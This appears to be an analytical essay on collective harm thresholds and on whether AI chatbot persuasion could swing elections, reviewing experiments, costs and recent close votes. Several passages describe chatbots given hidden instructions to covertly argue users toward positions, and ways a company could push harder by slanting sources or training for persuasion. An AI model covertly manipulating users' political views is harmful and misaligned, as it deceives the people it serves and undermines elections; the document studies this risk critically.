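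When a group is too small to reach the threshold, it is hard to dispute that one more contribution doesn't matter. But a group can be large enough and still predictably not act. Thousands of people might be willing to buy Richard's shirts, yet years of sales records would be good evidence that they won't. One more purchase then has almost no expected effect, even though a coordinated group could easily cross the threshold.

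The expected effect of many purchases can be far larger than the effect of one purchase multiplied by their number. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in extra buyers on top of Richard's usual 15,000, and the standard deviation stays at 500. A thousand extra buyers would add 0.16 of a shirt in expectation, two thousand would add about 114 shirts, and three thousand would add 2,500. Multiplying the effect of a single purchase by 3,000 would give an increase of only 0.0002 of a shirt.

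### Harms that seem to have no threshold

Every example so far has had a threshold, but the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that all collective harms do. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) recounts a case that Nefsky adapted from Parfit. Ten thousand thirsty men lie in the desert, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The water will be divided equally among the men, so each pint gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to feel. All the pints together would relieve the men's suffering, but Nefsky holds that no single pint has any chance of taking them over a threshold. If she is right, multiplying a pint's chance of crossing a threshold by the benefit of crossing it gives an expected benefit of zero.

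The usual reply is that ten thousand differences of zero can't add up to a large one. This argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, though removing all of them does. Nefsky answers that the puzzle is unsolved, so an argument of this form can't serve as a refutation.

Hedden has a better reply, based on comparisons instead of vague words like "heap" or "thirsty". If each outcome were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. It isn't, so at least one step must change the pain, even if nobody can feel the change. Similarly, two objects can differ in temperature by less than a thermometer can register.

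Hedden accepts, though, that some collective harms may have no step that makes things worse. In a hypothetical example, each switch on a machine slightly raises the intensity of a victim's pain but also changes its type, from burning to throbbing or back. Neighboring states might be too different in kind for either to be worse than the other, yet the final state is plainly far worse than the first. Climate change could be like this, since a little more warming harms some people and helps others in ways that can't be compared exactly.

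Even then, Hedden argues, uncertainty can give each person a reason not to flip a switch. Suppose there are *n* people, and you think the number of others who will flip is equally likely to be anything from zero to *n* − 1. Flipping and not flipping then give you the same chance of every outcome between the best and the worst. The only difference is that flipping replaces a 1 in *n* chance of the best outcome with a 1 in *n* chance of the worst. The argument depends on real ignorance about how many others will flip, and on a rule, rejected by some philosophers, for choosing between outcomes that can't be fully ranked.

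Nefsky's other doubt applies even if every contribution does some harm. It builds on a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. In Nefsky's variant there is only one victim, so each torturer does an expected harm of perhaps a fifth of a barely noticeable difference. If each torturer also gets a pleasant back massage for taking part, expected-value reasoning seems to justify every press.

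Chappell replies that we need to compare the totals. A thousand presses produce 200 barely noticeable increases in pain, which may last a long time, and a thousand short massages. If the massages are worth more in total, the objection is to trading one person's agony for many small pleasures, and it does not depend on the size of each contribution. If they are worth less, the average press does more harm than good, so pressing is wrong on expected value grounds.

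According to Isaacs and colleagues, Nefsky's own view is that giving up meat might in some sense help to prevent harm, even if it has little chance of changing the outcome. That could be a good reason to act, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely the harm is.

### Who is responsible when nobody was decisive?

In a race won by two votes, no single vote is decisive, but the winner's supporters together still decide the result. Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses harms of this form. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, so neither shot makes a difference given the other. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms no one by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

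Dividing the harm by the number of contributors is not a sound alternative. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. If you join four others who are already going, your equal share is 20 lives, which looks better than going elsewhere to save ten people by yourself. But the other four would have saved all the miners without you, so by joining them you let ten people die.

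The group of people who together cause a harm needs a boundary, because otherwise it could include anyone. If gunmen X and Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire had no part in the killing. Parfit therefore limited the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This correctly picks out the two gunmen, but it fails when there is more than one smallest group. If five people stand on a platform that needs only four for a rescue, any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away, which makes ten smallest groups. In Mississippi's Senate race, any 2,806 of Scott Colom's voters could have reversed the result by switching, and the definition gives no way to choose among these groups.

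Contributors' knowledge also matters. In Parfit's version of the desert case, the cart holds a thousand pints, and someone arrives with another pint when it is already full. That person has no moral reason to pour, but the thousand people before them did, because each had good grounds to think the water would reach the men. So even a theory about what people do together has to take into account what each person could have known about how close the group was to having enough.

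Some philosophers treat the group as the wrongdoer. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, object that the buyers of factory-farmed meat have no shared beliefs or intentions, so they are no more a single agent than the people riding on buses with a prime number of passengers. Blaming the group would also give each member no guidance about what to do.

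Parfit (1988) later withdrew the appeal to sets as well, arguing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame. In practice, what someone ought to do depends on the effects they have reason to expect. Suppose miners are equally likely to be in either of two flooding shafts. Closing one gate saves ten if they are in the first shaft, closing another saves ten if they are in the second, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is the right choice because it saves nine, while each of the others saves an expected five. This is so even though one of the other gates would certainly have saved ten.

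This makes X, one of the two gunmen, responsible for firing if Y might have missed, because X's shot raised the chance of a death. It works less well if X was certain that Y would kill the victim anyway. X's shot then added no expected harm, and it is hard to say what X did wrong without mentioning what the two did together.

Venkatesh argues that cases like this are common, because in competitive markets someone else will often do what one person declines to do. If a chemist turns down a job developing weapons, another chemist may take it. Each of several AI developers adding a little to the same risk could similarly offer the excuse that another developer would take its place. Such a contribution can make no difference even when it crosses the threshold, because another would have crossed it instead. Whether the excuse is true depends on how certain the replacement is and whether it would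 do as much harm.

### Finding the distance

An assessor who knows only that a threshold exists has to use the average effect, as Kagan's shopper does. But assessors often know more than that. Hedden points out that polls show voters roughly how close a race is, whereas shoppers have no comparable information about the supply of chicken. With such information, an assessor needs to compare the distance to the threshold with the total effect of the activity, rather than with one person's share of it. A covert chatbot that moves thousands of votes should therefore be compared to Richard's whole advertising campaign rather than to one of his customers.

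It also matters whether contributions accumulate, as unsold chickens do, or lapse, as votes do after the count, and whether anyone refills the buffer when it runs low. For years, Richard's sales records would have justified ignoring a single purchase. They would no longer do so if expected sales rose to 17,000, even though the threshold would still be 18,001 and each purchase would still add only one sale.

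## How much does AI persuasion change people's views?

Judging whether a persuasion campaign could push an outcome past a threshold requires an estimate of how far the campaign moves people, and estimates from chatbot experiments vary widely. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a policy by about one percentage point, while a single open argument with a chatbot moved it by 21 points.

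### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot service with the web search, voice and file features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined spent four weeks getting used to an ordinary version. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary version, and 632 of these finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion. The researchers paid everyone for holding at least ten conversations a week.

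The hidden instruction was mild, limiting the chatbot to one or two sentences in favor of basic income, at most once per conversation and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. The team chose basic income partly because many everyday subjects lead to it and partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Even so, the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

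On a three-question index, the covert chatbot moved opinion toward its side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), or about a thirtieth of the typical spread in people's answers. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one of the questions, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot, the covert chatbot changed the result by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation changed it by 21 points (17 to 25).

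The one-point figure is therefore quite uncertain. The data are consistent with no effect on the ballot question, a small backlash, or a shift of nearly four points, but not with anything close to 21 points. A shift of nearly four points would be large for a campaign, since *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect at any stage and no clear sign of one building up. Because the final effect was so small, the team dropped a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long any effect lasted.

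Some users noticed something wrong. On five-point scales, people with the slanted chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the payments may have kept some of them from leaving. The open conversation raised ratings on the same two questions by roughly ten times as much.

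### Paid conversations have much larger effects

The 21-point result is consistent with what other researchers find when they pay people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. In the largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training raised these figures to 15.9 and 26.1.

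These figures are points on a scale, not percentages of people. A nine-point rise could mean that everyone became a little more favorable without anyone changing sides. The open conversation in the basic income experiment moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, and the same shift showed up as 21 percentage points on the yes-or-no question. On the 100-point scale, that conversation was slightly less persuasive than the average conversation with an opponent in the Science study. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by about 1 point on that scale.

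Opinions of famous candidates seem harder to change. Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Across the Nature paper and the Science study, opposition voters often shifted by 10 points or more, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The effect also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic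 drugs, which most voters had probably thought about much less than Trump. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. Each argued by text about UK policies, ten in all, with people who weren't told whether their partner was human. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points out of 100, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough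 to be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the coached debaters' pace, about 55 words every minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters.

The results so far concern attitudes, but two sets of experiments also measured behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Persuasive conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in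 the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The comparison with canvassers ended by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Effect soon after | Effect later |
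|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert chatbot | 3,160 in all groups | Attitude, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Same experiment | Attitude, as a yes-or-no vote | 21 percentage points | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 | Attitude, 0–100 | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month (one model) |
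| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over 2,300 | Candidate preference, 0–100 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 6,923, including the donation study | Attitude, 0–100 | 12.9 points among those surveyed again | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 2,888 | Behavior: share of £1 given | 21.3 percentage points | AI's effect on a new donation undetectable after 4.5 months |
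| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | Behavior: real signatures | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | Does not apply |

How much AI changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In the first petition experiment, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the versions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). The second experiment also found no significant correlation across eight persuasion strategies. These tests could easily have missed a modest link, because they compared so few points and every strategy raised the signing rate by a similar amount. Stronger evidence is that opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signatures rose mainly among people who already did. In an election, the second effect would increase turnout among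 existing supporters, and each extra supporter who votes changes the margin half as much as a voter who switches sides.

None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus also takes less effort than going to the polls, and participants made the choice minutes after the conversation.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to chatbots. A survey experiment ensures that people receive the message by paying them to have the conversation, so its result measures only acceptance.

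The basic income experiment lets us divide the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion into these two steps. Assignment to the slanted chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one argument for its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 among people who received the message because of their assignment. If low reach explained the whole gap, this effect would be near 0.36, about five times as large. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the message's weaker effect on those who received it accounts for a factor of about five.

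One reason for the weakness is that the message was short. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. If chatbots persuade by supplying many claims quickly, an aside in a conversation about something else loses most of that advantage. Secrecy itself seems to matter less, since a covert chatbot can evidently persuade people who spend a whole conversation on its subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to present it favorably. The conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

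Timing also exaggerates the gap. Participants reported their views immediately after the open conversation, whereas some had last seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Persuasion fades quickly at first. In the Science and Nature studies, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline on an immigration question, from a gain of about 13 percentage points to about 5 after five weeks. If the open argument about basic income faded at that rate, its effect after a month would be around 0.14 standard deviations, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten.

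Some direct evidence from the covert group suggests that the effect fades. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the message within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. But the researchers ran this comparison after seeing the results, and people who had just been discussing money or work may differ from the rest of the group.

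It is unclear whether more frequent mentions would have worked better. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of users with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence against repetition, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

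### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional campaign methods. In their two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots and videos of human advocates were about equally persuasive, so the cost difference comes almost entirely from assumptions about reach and about how well survey results carry over to real life.

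For traditional campaigning, Chen and colleagues used video advertisements that viewers can't skip, which cost $50 per thousand viewings. Surveys overstate the effect an advertisement has at home because participants are made to watch it attentively, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. This reduces the lasting effect from five percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings, at a cost of $100.

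Researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to chatbots. Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, including computing. Offering a dollar to take part reduced the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through the survey site Prolific cost $2.39. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have the full five-point lasting effect, so that 20 conversations would persuade one voter. On that assumption, the three methods cost $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

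Chatbots look cheaper here only because the comparison assumes that they keep 100% of their survey effect outside the survey, while advertisements keep 1%. If advertisements kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were conservative about advertisements and may have been generous to chatbots. The people they recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey participants did, which suggests that 100% is too high.

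Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that newer chatbots now persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. On the immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, chatbots' cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of a survey effect would occur in real life.

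Finding enough people willing to talk to the chatbot is also a problem. The Meta advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

### Could a determined company do better?

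Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk chatbots pose to democracies, because people seldom have the conversations that those experiments pay them to have. Their own study made such conversations more common by paying for regular use and adding features to bring up economics. They estimate that without those features, reaching the same share of users would have taken another 11 weeks. They also cite figures from Anthropic showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.5% rate, someone who had ten chatbot conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. The people who do bring up politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and their minds are usually the hardest to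 change.

There is also a good case for the other side, much of it from the same paper. A company trying to win an argument could use more than one or two sentences per conversation. It could slant the sources the chatbot draws on. It could also train the model to persuade, in addition to instructing it to, which the Science study found could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Its users might have relied on the product for years, whereas the participants had known theirs for a month and had agreed to a study that warned them about possible persuasive content. The company could also contact people first. Campaigns already send billions of text messages per election cycle, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, and some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

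If a company made its chatbot push harder, the persuasion would be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. A program that predicts user preferences scored the new replies 0.41 standard deviations below the covert ones. Outside auditors could also ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers change. It is unclear how much the risk of being noticed would restrain a company, because the participants' complaints were mild and the experiment couldn't show whether unpaid users would have left.

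Survey experiments are therefore the better guide to the effect of a political conversation once it starts, and the field experiment to the effect of one restrained, hidden instruction. For any other campaign, a rough estimate has to combine reach, the effect on those reached, and the share of that effect that lasts. Suppose a company drew a tenth of voters into an open argument with a chatbot about a policy like basic income a month before a referendum. If the argument moved them by 21 percentage points and two-fifths of that lasted, the average effect across the electorate would be 0.1 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.8 points. That is close to the covert chatbot's effect on its own users, and recruiting a tenth of the electorate would be very difficult. In a presidential race, with Lin's 2 to 3 points out of 100 and a third of the effect lasting, the same reach would move average candidate preference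 by less than a tenth of a point.

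## Could an effect of that size decide an election?

To turn the result of a persuasion study into an election risk, multiply the effect on users by the share of voters who are users. Double that to get the shift in the margin, and multiply by the density at the threshold:

chance of changing the result ≈ effect × reach × 2 × density at the threshold

Velez and colleagues measured a one-point effect for their covert chatbot. If a tenth of voters used a chatbot like it, the margin would change by 0.2 points (one point times a tenth, doubled), the same shift as in the earlier worked example. A shift of that size has a 2.0% chance of changing the winner of a level race.

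Reach here means the share of voters who use the chatbot, whether or not it raises the subject with them. The one-point figure is an average over all participants, including the 40% who never received the message, so multiplying it by 60% would adjust for them twice.

A reach of a tenth may be too high for a campaign that depends on people bringing up the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. A provider that served half of those people would reach about 4% of US adults.

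| Assumption | Shift in the margin, in points | Chance of changing a level race |
|---|---|---|
| One-point effect, 10% reach | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Reach of 50% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Reach of 4% | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| Two-fifths of the effect left on polling day | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| Users three-quarters as likely to vote as other people | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Effect brings out supporters instead of switching votes | 0.1 | 1.0% |
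| Reach of 4% and two-fifths of the effect left | 0.03 | 0.3% |

Each row after the first changes only what it lists. Turnout appears twice because it affects how many users vote, and because an extra supporter who votes shifts the margin half as much as a voter who switches sides.

The chance of changing the winner is nearly proportional to the effect, so the study's uncertainty about the effect carries over almost unchanged. With 10% reach, the campaign has a 7.3% chance of changing a level race if the effect is at the top of the one-point figure's 95% interval (3.7 points). At the bottom (−1.6 points), the message backfires, and the campaign has a 3.2% chance of electing the candidate it opposed. If plausible effects follow a bell curve with the study's estimate as its mean and the standard error of 1.36 points as its spread, the probability of a backfire is a little over one in five.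 The average chance of changing the winner in either direction is then 2.7%, higher than the 2.0% at the one-point estimate because backfires change winners too.

The researchers' three-question index is more precise and suggests a somewhat larger effect. If the index and the ballot question moved in the same ratio as in the open conversation, the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations on the index would correspond to about 2 points on a ballot (interval 0 to 4). That would double the chance of deciding a level race, to 4% (interval 0 to 8%).

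But all of these numbers concern basic income, and a candidate would probably be harder to promote. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. A chatbot also has fewer chances to bring up a candidate. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the midterms, compared with 4.5% about everyday money and work, even though the experiment ran in the months before the vote.

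### Which way does the push go?

The one-point figure is misleading here because it combines movement in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each user's own position on basic income. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations toward the policy, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. These figures average to 0.034 if about a third of the users were opponents, and in that case the net movement was only about 0.005 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would then have barely changed the vote shares in a referendum among these users.

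Someone trying to win an election would push everyone toward the same candidate, but the average effect would still be less than a full point. In the experiment, nearly every user started on the opposite side from the chatbot and so had a vote to switch. In an evenly split race, half of the users already back the candidate the chatbot promotes. If one in a hundred of the other half switches, the effect across all users is half a point, the margin moves by 0.1 points rather than 0.2, and the chance of changing the result falls from 2.0% to 1.0%. The campaign might make up some of the difference by getting its existing supporters to vote or by stopping some of them from defecting.

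Opponents may also push back. In Moldova's October 2024 referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution, voters faced strong pressure from both sides. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), the election observation report of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes illicit payments to influence voters and active disinformation from abroad, which Moldovan authorities attributed mainly to Russia and pro-Russian groups. The observers also found that the most visible campaigners were the government and the ruling party, which supported a yes vote, and that officials misused public resources. Thirteen groups registered to campaign for yes and two for no, and yes won narrowly. Counting only the foreign interference, or only the government's campaign, would have badly overstated the net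 shift.

### How often is an election close enough?

In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) found that one in 89,000 votes in past US congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In state legislative elections, which have smaller electorates, the figure was one in 15,000.

These frequencies imply a density under the earlier rule for one switched vote, where a vote's chance of being decisive is 200 times the density divided by the number of voters. If the average congressional race drew 100,000 votes, a chance of one in 89,000 corresponds to a density of about 0.56% per point. A 0.2-point shift in a congressional race picked at random would then have about a 1 in 900 chance of changing the winner, compared with 1 in 50 in a race that forecasters call even. The 1 in 900 estimate is rough because one-vote finishes are so rare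 that it depends on a few races, and Mulligan and Hunter found that recounts affect how often such finishes occur.

By contrast, 537 ballots in Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election. Geruso and Spears (2020), in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, used thousands of simulated elections from published forecasting models to estimate how often a small number of ballots would decide the outcome. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 6 that 75,000 ballots or fewer in a single state decide the presidency, and a chance of more than 1 in 40 that 7,500 or fewer do. They attribute these narrow margins to the Electoral College and find that a national popular vote would very rarely be so close.

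Their figures can be used to check the formula. In a state that casts five million votes, a net gain of 7,500 changes the margin by 0.15 points. If a campaign gained at least that many in every swing state, it would reverse any result the other candidate had won by less than 7,500 votes. The chance of such a result is about half of the 1 in 40, or slightly over 1.2%, compared with the formula's 1.5% for a level race.

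Several national votes elsewhere have recently been decided by less than a percentage point. Interfax-Ukraine's *Moldova's Constitutional Court upholds results of referendum on European integration* gives the Moldovan count. *Peru* (Hubenko, 2026) reports Keiko Fujimori's win over Roberto Sánchez in June 2026, and DW reported that Abelardo de la Espriella led Iván Cepeda by less than a point in Colombia's initial count the same month. The last column shows how many voters would have had to use a covert chatbot to change the result if one in a hundred of those users switched from the winning side.

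| Vote | Result | Margin, in points | Voters needed to reverse it | Reach needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova, EU referendum | 749,719 to 739,155 | 0.71 | 5,283 | 35% |
| Peru, presidential runoff | 9,223,396 to 9,173,755 | 0.27 | 24,821 | 13% |
| Colombia, presidential runoff | 49.66% to 48.70% | 0.96 | 0.48% of voters | 48% |

If half of the users already supported the losing side, the required reach would double, to 27% in Peru and nearly 100% in Colombia. So even in these very close races, the effect that Velez and colleagues measured could have changed the result only if the chatbot were dominant. The elections in the table were also chosen for their close results, so, as Neyman warned, the table can't show how likely such a close finish is.

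### Romania in 2024 and the United States in 2026

In late 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, then examined when courts may do this. According to G4Media, the Commission described the decision as based on interference through social media and the misuse of digital technologies and AI in favor of one candidate. The Commission declined to rule on whether the decision was right. According to Radio Romania International, it advised that courts should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified information, and it said that violations in online campaigns are extremely difficult to prove.

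A court accepted the allegation that AI played a part in that election, but no one measured its effect. To show that the interference decided the outcome, an investigator would need to know how many votes it moved and compare that number with the margin. In a first round from which two candidates advance, the relevant margin is the favored candidate's lead over the third-place candidate, not the distance to 50%. Even a good estimate of the votes moved by the whole online operation would not show how much of that effect depended on AI, since paid influencers and fake accounts don't require it.

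There is much better information about how campaigns used AI in the November 2026 US midterms than about what it achieved. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. In an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, 69% of the AI ads it identified did not disclose that AI was used to make them.

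Republicans then lost heavily, as *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports. In Texas, for example, the Senate race was won by James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake images or video). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had run an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read out the candidate's real social media posts, according to PolitiFact.

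These losses rule out an enormous effect, but not one of the size at issue here. A party that loses by three points after a wave of AI ads might have lost by three and a half without them. Election results alone can't distinguish that from no effect, because nobody ran the same election without the ads. Some of the $187 million would also presumably have bought conventional ads instead, so the marginal risk is only what the AI versions added beyond ordinary advertising.

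AI conversations are closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, sometimes to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in strongly Republican West Virginia, used one of these chatbots. A race like that is so unlikely to end in a near tie that even a very persuasive chatbot would have had little chance of changing the winner. Campaigns that are far behind have good reason to try new methods, but their results provide little evidence about whether those methods could decide a close race.

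### Couldn't anything matter in a close election?

Velez and colleagues remark that their small effect could matter in a close election. A skeptic can reply that so could many ordinary events. Rain, a traffic jam or one more week of television ads might move the 2,806 voters who could have reversed Mississippi's Senate race.

The skeptic is right that the remark tells us almost nothing by itself. To be informative, it needs a number, such as the 1.0% above, and a comparison with other influences of the same size. Comparing a deliberate campaign with rain supports treating the two differently.

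A small effect can decide an election without giving anyone power over the result. Suppose that weather shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and is equally likely to help either candidate. It would change the winner in about 1.6% of evenly matched races, but each candidate's chance of winning would stay at 50%, and the forecast's standard deviation would rise only from 4 points to 4.005. A campaign that always shifts the margin 0.2 points toward the same candidate would change the winner in 2.0% of these races, and it does give someone power over the result because it raises that candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%.

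Ordinary advertising is a harder comparison, because it also deliberately pushes voters in one direction. Velez and colleagues describe the covert chatbot's effect on how favorably voters see a candidate as comparable to that of campaign ads. A 1% or 2% chance of changing the result should be as alarming when it comes from ads as when it comes from a chatbot, so any case for treating AI as a separate danger has to rest on features that ads lack.

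The most important of these is that one provider can shift many races at once. Velez and colleagues open their paper with an episode from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Whatever caused it, a fault or an order inside one company can evidently reach users everywhere on the same day. If a provider moved the margin by 0.2 points toward one party in all 435 House races, that party would gain about half a seat on average, at the historical density of 0.56% per point. The effects of hundreds of unrelated local campaigns, some for each party, would largely cancel out.

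A shift of half a seat would seldom change control of the House. The chance is about 1.3% if the forecast of seats is a bell curve centered on an even split with a standard deviation of 15 seats. But a global provider could try to influence many elections. If it gave a 0.2-point push in each of 50 evenly matched national elections with independent results, it would have nearly a two in three chance of changing at least one outcome. Large social networks and broadcasters already have some of this power, so the provider would differ from them in degree.

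At the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots, persuading 2,806 Mississippi voters would cost about $135,000 to $208,000. Even if only 14% of the survey effect survived outside the survey, the cost would be no more than about $1.5 million, which is small for a Senate race. Reaching enough voters is harder. At the response rate Chen and colleagues got on Meta's platforms, showing their advertisement to all of the roughly 967,000 people who voted in Mississippi would have produced about 8,600 conversations and 430 persuaded voters, even on the generous assumption that the whole survey effect carried over. A company that already has the users doesn't face this problem, and a campaign with a list of phone numbers may not either.

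Concealment matters mainly because it prevents the usual remedy, a reply. A candidate can answer an attack ad they see but not a message they don't know exists, so covert persuasion is more likely to remain one-sided. Concealment also keeps the effect small, at least on the evidence of the basic income experiment.

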